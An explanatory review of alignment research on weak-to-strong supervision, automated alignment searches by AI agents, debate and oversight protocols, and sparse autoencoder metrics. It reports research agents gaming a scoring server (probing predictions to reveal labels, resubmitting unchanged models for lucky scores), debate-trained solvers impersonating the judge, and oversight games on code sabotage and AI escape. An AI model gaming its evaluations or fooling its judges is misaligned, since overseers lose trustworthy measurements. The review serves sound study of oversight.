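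Tests outside the training domain can also make weak supervision look worse than it is. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares several ways of training reward models on weak labels. It separates the points a model would lose in a new domain even with true labels from the additional points lost because the labels are weak. The best method, ANCHOR, scored 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from the new domain, and three others scored 6.27 to 8.05 points below it. The change of domain accounted for 5.22 of these points on average, so weak labels account for about 0.2 points for ANCHOR and 1 to 3 for the others. Proportionally, the methods differ much more in the loss from weak labels than in the total loss.

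Even careful tuning does not reliably close the gap on harder tasks. In the testbed where a 0.5B model supervises a 4B one, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. That result was the benchmark for the AI agents that later searched for better methods.

### Doing without the supervisor

If a weak teacher can make a student worse, it may be better to leave the teacher out. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a model already knows without any outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a model labels a dataset itself. A search algorithm starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum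 as correct. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, this method did moderately worse than training on true labels with an 8B Llama model and about as well with a 70B one (90.9% against 92.0%). True labels lost most of their advantage with the larger model. Size may not be the only reason, because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 8B model but used LoRA for the 70B one.

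Their controls also show that a teacher's accuracy cannot predict PGR by itself, because it matters which mistakes the labels contain as well as how many. They randomly flipped some true labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. Prompting a model with these labels worked substantially worse than prompting it with the model's own.

The method depends on the model already having the right concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Even a weak teacher could have passed on some information about that preference.

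Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for more realistic failures. They asked models to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. They did not test weak-to-strong methods, but the confidence loss could have the same weakness. Because it reinforces the student's own answers, it will also reinforce answers to the wrong question if the student is more inclined to answer that one.

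One of their experiments tested models of two sizes on telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, after training on data that was almost entirely safe, as real data would be. An easy-to-hard method, which learns from true labels on trivial number comparisons and applies the result to the harder task, reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70B Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8B model. No other method exceeded 0.75 at either size. An unsupervised method reached 0.75 with the 8B model, beating the easy-to-hard method, when it had equal numbers of safe and malicious examples.

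## Methods found on small models and tried on larger ones

AI agents can now invent and test hundreds of alignment methods, and using small models makes each attempt quick. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic had agents search for methods on small models, then tried some of those methods on larger ones. One method did not measurably improve Claude Sonnet 4. Ten others still worked on open models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. Neither study tested whether the best method on the small model was also the best on the larger one.

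### Nine agents and a 4B student

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the testbed in which a 0.5B Qwen model supervises a 4B one. The 4B model had to learn which of two chat answers is better, using only the smaller model's labels. The best human-tuned method had recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). After five days and roughly $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

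The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR. Some agents exploited this. In one loop, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed single predictions to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. But the legitimate entries also got feedback from the test set that produced the final 0.97, so that figure still reflects some selection.

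Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best ideas on other tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. On checking maths answers, the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 and the second 0.75. On checking code, the best idea reached 0.47, still about double the best result from the human-tuned methods, while the second made performance worse. The second idea relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker for code than for maths. The two ideas kept their order on both new tasks, but someone who saw only the maths results would have thought the second was safe to use on other tasks.

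### The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4

The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and corrects them before training. It first asks the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong on different kinds of example, and combines them with the student's answers using Bayes' rule.

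Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on similar examples, prefers B. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 0.42, and the teacher's choice would stand. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions improve the estimate of the teacher's errors, and the method repeats this cycle once more.

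On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully, much like the 52% case above. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. They only asked it to choose A or B in a single token, and did not let it reason first or try other ways of scoring the answers.

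That explanation is plausible but untested, and several things changed between the search and this trial.

| | During the search | On Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3, 4B | Claude Sonnet 4, size not public |
| Data | Public chat preferences | Production comparisons of helpfulness |
| Training system | Research sandbox | Production infrastructure |
| Score | PGR | Points on a held-out evaluation |

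The student's weak preferences could have come from harder comparisons, the model itself or the wording of the question, rather than from the model's size. The two scores also aren't comparable, because converting 0.5 points into a PGR would require the teacher's score and the ceiling on the new data.

It is also unclear whether the method tried on Sonnet 4 was the agents' best. Anthropic's summary describes it as their most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the label-correction method, with a PGR of 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. The technical post is more specific and so probably right, which would mean the agents' best method was not tried on Sonnet 4.

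### Ten methods on larger open models

In the August study, Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten alignment failures, with five Claude Opus 4.8 agents working in parallel. On each of three to five benchmarks, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The table shows the best score in each search and the larger model used afterwards.

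| Failure | Small model | Gap closed on it | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
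| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7 |

On every larger model, the selected method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Four of the ten moves to a larger model, including the largest move, also changed the model family, so the methods weren't tied to one developer's models. Still, half of the moves only doubled the model size, and no larger model exceeded 14B parameters.

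Chen and colleagues also audited the larger models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. The treated models did at least as well as the untreated ones. Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark, but not the audit, to help choose which method to take forward, so the audit is the cleaner test.

For each failure, they had picked whichever of the search's top three methods did best on that benchmark. They never ran the other two on the larger model, so neither test shows how the methods rank at that size.

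In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues checked part of the ranking by changing the test while keeping the model fixed. For two failures, they audited methods from different places in the search's ranking. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the search's ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
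| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Method chosen for testing | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones, but methods ranked at the top did little better than those ranked in the middle. On deception, the middling method scored slightly better than the chosen one, though well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that models this small may have little room for further improvement. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations. If the same pattern held on larger models, choosing the wrong method from the top half would do little harm.

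### How a long search flatters its winner

The method with the highest score in a long search usually had some luck as well as merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for how much its score overstates its quality. When noise is independent between candidates, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between methods. κ is how many standard deviations the highest of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, which is about 1.0 for four draws and 2.6 for 150.

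Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for the real differences and 4 points for the noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and h² is 9/25, or 0.36. The best of 150 methods would appear to be about 13 points above average, but only 4.7 of those would be real. The best of four would appear to be about 5 points above average, with just under 2 of those real. The longer search finds a better method, but it also exaggerates that method's lead by much more.

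Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results, and some of their agents tried to exploit it. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three.

Checks on side effects can have the same problem. A method passed the August study's capability check unless its score fell clearly below the untrained model's, which allowed drops of about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues found that all ten reported methods made models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten methods would show a drop by chance.

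In some settings luck adds very little. On 58 classification datasets, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared the best test score among a set of candidates with the test score of the candidate chosen using separate validation data. The difference was 0.11 points of accuracy with two candidates and 0.27 with eighty. PGR is noisier than accuracy, but luck is still a poor explanation for a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, especially since the same method reached 0.94 on maths.

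A search can also overfit by finding a method that exploits a pattern present in one dataset or model but absent elsewhere. Repeating the run with new seeds won't expose this, because the method will win every time. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. Shortcuts of this kind also worked on harder test questions, because the same patterns were present there.

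Chen and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting by giving agents only one benchmark to improve. In a search on prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third, but it closed 69.4% on a fourth, which tests agents that use tools. The result was clearer in three larger searches on jailbreaks, where each winner did well on its own benchmark but its average change on the tests it was not optimised for was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

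Repeated use of a benchmark doesn't always lead to overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) had research agents optimise models on eight datasets, then described each winning strategy to a fresh agent in 32 tokens. The fresh agents largely matched the original results. A description that short can include little about the quirks of one test set. This protection failed when the agents had access to the validation data. The April agents gained roughly that access when they worked out labels from the server's scores. The protection may also be weaker for the August methods, which grew more complex during every search. The winning method for deception combines six kinds of training example.

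*AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents can also overfit when they use the same validation set to guide a search and to choose its winner. The April study used its chat data for both purposes. The August study required gains on several benchmarks at once and kept another benchmark and the audit out of the search, which may be one reason its methods carried over better.

### Searching on the large model itself

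Chen and colleagues also ran a search directly on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

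That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but it doesn't test transfer because none of it came from a small model. The audit was also the score the agent was trying to improve, so the 65% partly reflects luck in which attempt scored highest. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

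Further searches on a 32B and a 72B model also started from scratch. The agents did not face the same failures and scoring as on the small models, so these searches can't show whether the same methods win at different sizes. They do show how much a ranking can depend on the rules. On the 32B model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed a check for needless refusals, and the eventual winner scored 21.6.

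### Why the results can both be right

The August methods had to beat an untreated model on widely studied failures, and for each failure Chen and colleagues had picked a small model with plenty of room to improve. In another version of the same report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) limit the claim to such failures. In the April trial, a method had to improve a production model on production data, so a method could easily pass the August test and fail the April one.

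The methods also needed different things from the larger model. About three quarters of the August methods used the model's own answers as training data. The winning method for deception, for example, trains a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. A more capable model will usually supply better answers. The method tried on Sonnet 4 needed the model to show a clear preference between two answers in a single token, which is a more fragile requirement. Only one method was tried on Sonnet 4, so a single failure would not be surprising even if most methods transferred well.

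Wen and colleagues expect some rankings to change with model size. In their search, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed, which they attribute to the small models' limited abilities. They think these methods might work on more capable models, and that agents searching directly on a large model might find better methods than those that did best on a small one.

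Running all three finalists for each August failure on the larger model would have begun to test this, with 30 training runs instead of ten. But the finalists may often have been variants of one recipe, since the agents tended to converge. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Comparing the best method of each type would be more informative, and for sycophancy this has already been done on the small model. On the 2B model, searches restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Allowing agents to add a term that trains the model towards a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%. Running the three winning methods on the 4B model would show whether their ranking holds.

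## Debate and other oversight protocols as the judge falls behind

A judge who knows less than a model can get help from other models, or from the model itself. An oversight protocol sets the rules for that help, such as who argues and for which answer. The judge's verdicts could then train the stronger model, as labels from a weak teacher can. Debate, the best-known protocol, usually beats having one model argue for an answer picked at random. Its lead over other alternatives is much less stable and depends partly on how weak the judge is.

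### Judging alone, consultancy and debate

In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, a stronger model argues for an answer and the judge can question it before deciding. In debate, two stronger models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Debate's supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so better debaters would lead to better verdicts.

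In standard consultancy, researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, so a judge who always accepts it scores as well as the consultant would, which makes open consultancy much harder to beat.

### Four judges and nine tasks

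*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these protocols on nine tasks, using 128 two-option questions from each. Three tasks relied on an article that only the stronger model could read. In five, the judge could see everything the stronger model could, and the questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, school maths and graduate-level science. The ninth used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

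Debate beat standard consultancy on every task. The table shows how it compared with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

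Much of debate's success in the middle column comes from passing information from the article to the judges. All four judges did better when they could read the article themselves than they did with debate.

The last column doesn't change steadily with judge strength. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging equally capable debaters, so there was no capability gap. On that reading, only the other two judges are informative, and one shows a small benefit while the other shows no benefit distinguishable from noise.

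### Who picks the answer

Kenton and colleagues then looked only at the consultancies where the consultant happened to argue for the answer it would have chosen, which approximates open consultancy. They sorted the debates similarly, treating the debater who argued for the model's own choice as the one under supervision.

On the article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The models and transcripts were the same as before, so debate lost its lead only because the consultant no longer argued for answers it thought were wrong.

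Judges mostly believed the open consultant whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. If the stronger model is right with probability a, and the judge is right with probability r when the model is right and w when it is wrong, the judge's overall accuracy is

a · r + (1 − a) · w

Suppose that with consultancy the judge is correct 90% of the time when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong, and that with debate these figures are 80% and 60% (invented numbers). If the model is right 60% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy is 72% with debate and 66% with consultancy. If the model is right 90% of the time, it is 78% with debate and 84% with consultancy. The ranking reverses when the model is right 75% of the time, although neither protocol has changed. As models improve, average accuracy will therefore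 tend to favour protocols under which the judge defers to the model, even when an overseer cares most about catching the remaining mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar pattern in people. They gave 192 participants four hard questions each, on medicine, law and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the model they could consult was usually right. The model's direct answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

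Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but this analysis was unplanned. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Debate has helped human judges more than standard consultancy has. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 improved from 63.2% to 70.1% accuracy after a debate, while those who heard one consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. AI judges may be poor substitutes for people, though. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068).

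### Critics that know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate against open consultancy with newer models. One model proposed a solution, a critic free to agree or disagree assessed it, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The gain in the table is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

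| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

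The gap in solving ability doesn't predict the gain. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate clearly helped only the first. (A simpler prompt for the judge halved that gain to 7.3 points, still well clear of chance.)

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones was a better predictor of gains. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at this than the judge alone. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. The judges in those two pairs also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution 67–82% of the time under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

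In a later update that adds maths problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky and colleagues) describes the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. This fits the result for Gemma 7B. If it holds generally, debate's advantage over consultancy will disappear once the judge falls too far behind.

### A protocol that overtakes debate with weaker judges

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking of protocols changes as the judge gets weaker. In their protocol, two models that disagree try to find the specific point causing their disagreement. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. The judge sees the whole exchange. In debate, neither model can change its answer.

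With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two experts, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger groups of judges. This is because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so accuracy under collaboration barely depends on the judge. Accuracy under debate should rise as the judge improves, and should eventually overtake accuracy under collaboration.

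The evidence for the crossing is weaker than the explanation for it. The averages cover 367 questions from three benchmarks, so each difference between the two protocols has a standard error of roughly four points if their errors are independent. Debate's leads with stronger judges are smaller than that. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the judges by their unaided scores on each benchmark, and on one benchmark two judges were only two questions apart.

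Collaboration's overall lead over debate is much clearer, at 62.1% to 49.2% across two pairs of experts and two weak judges. But exactly one expert was right on each question, so picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than debate. Always siding with the better expert would have scored 64.6%. Showing the judge independent arguments from both experts, with no interaction, scored 57.0%.

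A judge who accepts nearly every agreement will also rarely catch a falsehood that both experts agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest, but a developer might most want to check that honesty.

### Elo ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap widens. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and use Elo ratings, familiar from chess, for skill in each role. The overseer wins with probability

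P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Skill at a particular game is not the same as general ability, g, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. They link the two with a line in three pieces:

E(g) = E_low, if g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E_low + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂
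E(g) = E_high, if g ≥ g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play usefully, and above g₂ more ability makes no difference. In between, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Overseers and their opponents have separate lines relating general ability to skill.

Engels and colleagues fitted such lines for four games. In Debate, a judge must choose the right answer after hearing both sides. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

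More capable models were better judges in Debate, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge, perhaps because the true and false sides both had stronger advocates. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the saboteur more than the overseer. Stronger saboteurs produced more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

They then estimated the chance of overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer, allowing a chain in which each model, once checked, oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance both succeed 49% of the time. With the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success, the estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

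These figures don't show that debate is the best oversight method. The games involve different tasks and different ways of winning, so a developer worried about sabotaged code couldn't use Mafia instead. A judge who guesses also wins Debate half the time, so its 51.7% is barely better than guessing, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models tested spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

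The same model can still show how two protocols for one task might change places. Hold the overseer fixed and let Δ be its gap in general ability. On the sloping part of the line, the overseer's rating advantage is

M(Δ) = c − mΔ

where c is its advantage when there is no gap and m is how much skill at the game the opponent gains per point of general ability. Suppose protocol A has c = 200 and m = 1, and protocol B has c = 50 and m = 0.25 (invented numbers). With no gap, A succeeds 76% of the time and B 57%. At a gap of 200 points both succeed 50% of the time, and at 400 points A succeeds 24% of the time and B 43%. Measuring both slopes on the same task would give some warning of such a reversal.

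### Training against the judge

Almost all of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Such training could teach a model to exploit the judge's errors, much as PPO can teach a model to exploit a reward model. The protocol that looks best before training might then be the easiest to exploit.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that debate is theoretically guaranteed to produce accurate verdicts only after the debaters have finished training against the judge. They suspected that existing training favoured the unaided judge, because models are trained far more to answer questions than to judge arguments. Honesty training may also have made debaters less effective when assigned the wrong answer.

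They replied that testing untrained models is a sensible first step, and they imitated training by having debaters pick the most persuasive of four arguments. This seemed to make the debaters more persuasive without clearly changing the judge's accuracy, but it applies much weaker pressure than real training. Later that year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that trained debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which an earlier attempt had failed to show.

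The most direct test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic and earned more reward the lower the judge's confidence in the solution.

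Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the baseline. Training with an answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between it and the baseline. The difference between debate and the baseline was larger later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but fell in the baseline while the judge's approval kept rising. About nine in ten baseline solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic 30% of the way through training.

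Some results in this experiment would have been hard to predict from untrained models. In 2024, three rounds of debate were no better than one, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening argument. In the training experiment, letting the solver answer the critic didn't help with the standard judge either. But with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words, debate with a rebuttal did best, debate without one came second and the baseline came last.

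Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation than the baseline. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started far lower but reached a similar peak during training, so its behaviour before training was a poor guide to its eventual performance.

Debate may have stayed stable partly because it trained more slowly. Its learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some exploitation might have appeared later. Slower training can't easily explain debate's higher peak, but that lead is only two points, and the statistical test for it overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

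Debate also needed a limit of 50 to 150 words on the critic's objections. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The 2026 study concludes that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution even with a word limit. So debate's advantage over the baseline depends on how tightly the rules restrict the critic, as well as on the gap between the judge and the model.

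## Sparse autoencoder designs and the metrics that rank them

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for breaking those numbers into recognisable concepts. Most rankings of SAE designs held across the sizes tested, but one clearly reversed. Nobody has a true list of the concepts in a language model, so these rankings rely on proxy metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of the common metrics fail basic tests.

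### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a vector of activations, x. It has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE describes this vector with a longer list of numbers called latents, only a few of which are active at once. The original design computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector h holds the strength of each latent, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Each column of W_D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. Training minimises

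‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the strengths of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ makes the SAE sparser.

An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is its number of latents. Its sparsity level, L0, is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Increasing either one makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison of designs has to match both.

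Sparsity can also distort the concepts. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of what a general one should represent. If one latent stands for female names and another for the name "Lily", both should be active on "Lily", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by turning the first into "female names except Lily". In feature splitting, the latent for a general concept such as punctuation disappears, leaving only latents for commas, full stops and so on.

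*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that absorption appeared as dictionaries grew in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily" because a specialised latent did so instead. A design that resists absorption might therefore look unremarkable with a small dictionary but much better with a large one.

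### How the designs differ

The L1 penalty in the original design, ‖h‖₁, also shrinks latents that should be active. TopK removes the penalty and keeps the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

Suppose k is 2 and the batch contains two tokens. The first token has latent values of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2, and the second has 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

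JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero whenever its value is below that threshold.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training loss. They train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another, with the loss

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. (A small extra term keeps latents from falling out of use.) In the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every token without help from the rest. If a "female names" latent among them ignored "Lily", a specialised latent further down the list couldn't make up for it in the smallest reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer than for an ordinary SAE. The main experiment used BatchTopK to choose the active latents,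 which makes a plain BatchTopK SAE the closest comparison.

### TopK's growing lead over ReLU

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0, and that their advantage grew with dictionary size.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in some of these experiments. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents reduced this to 7%, even in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

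With k fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. A dictionary of 65,000 latents on a 160M model is therefore not comparable to one of the same width on a 2B model.

Gao and colleagues warned that better reconstruction isn't always an improvement. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by giving each possible activation its own direction, but it would reveal no structure.

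### Does Matryoshka lead, and does its lead grow?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a broader set of tests with eight metrics, and used it to compare seven designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
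| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts when it activates |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept, such as a text's language |
| Absorption | How much specialised latents take over from general ones, such as "starts with S" |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) and leave another alone (the language spoken there) |
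| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents harms recognition of that concept alone |

SCR has the same form as PGR. If a biased classifier scores 60%, an unbiased one scores 90%, and removing the "gender" latents raises the biased one to 72%, the SCR is 12/30, or 0.4.

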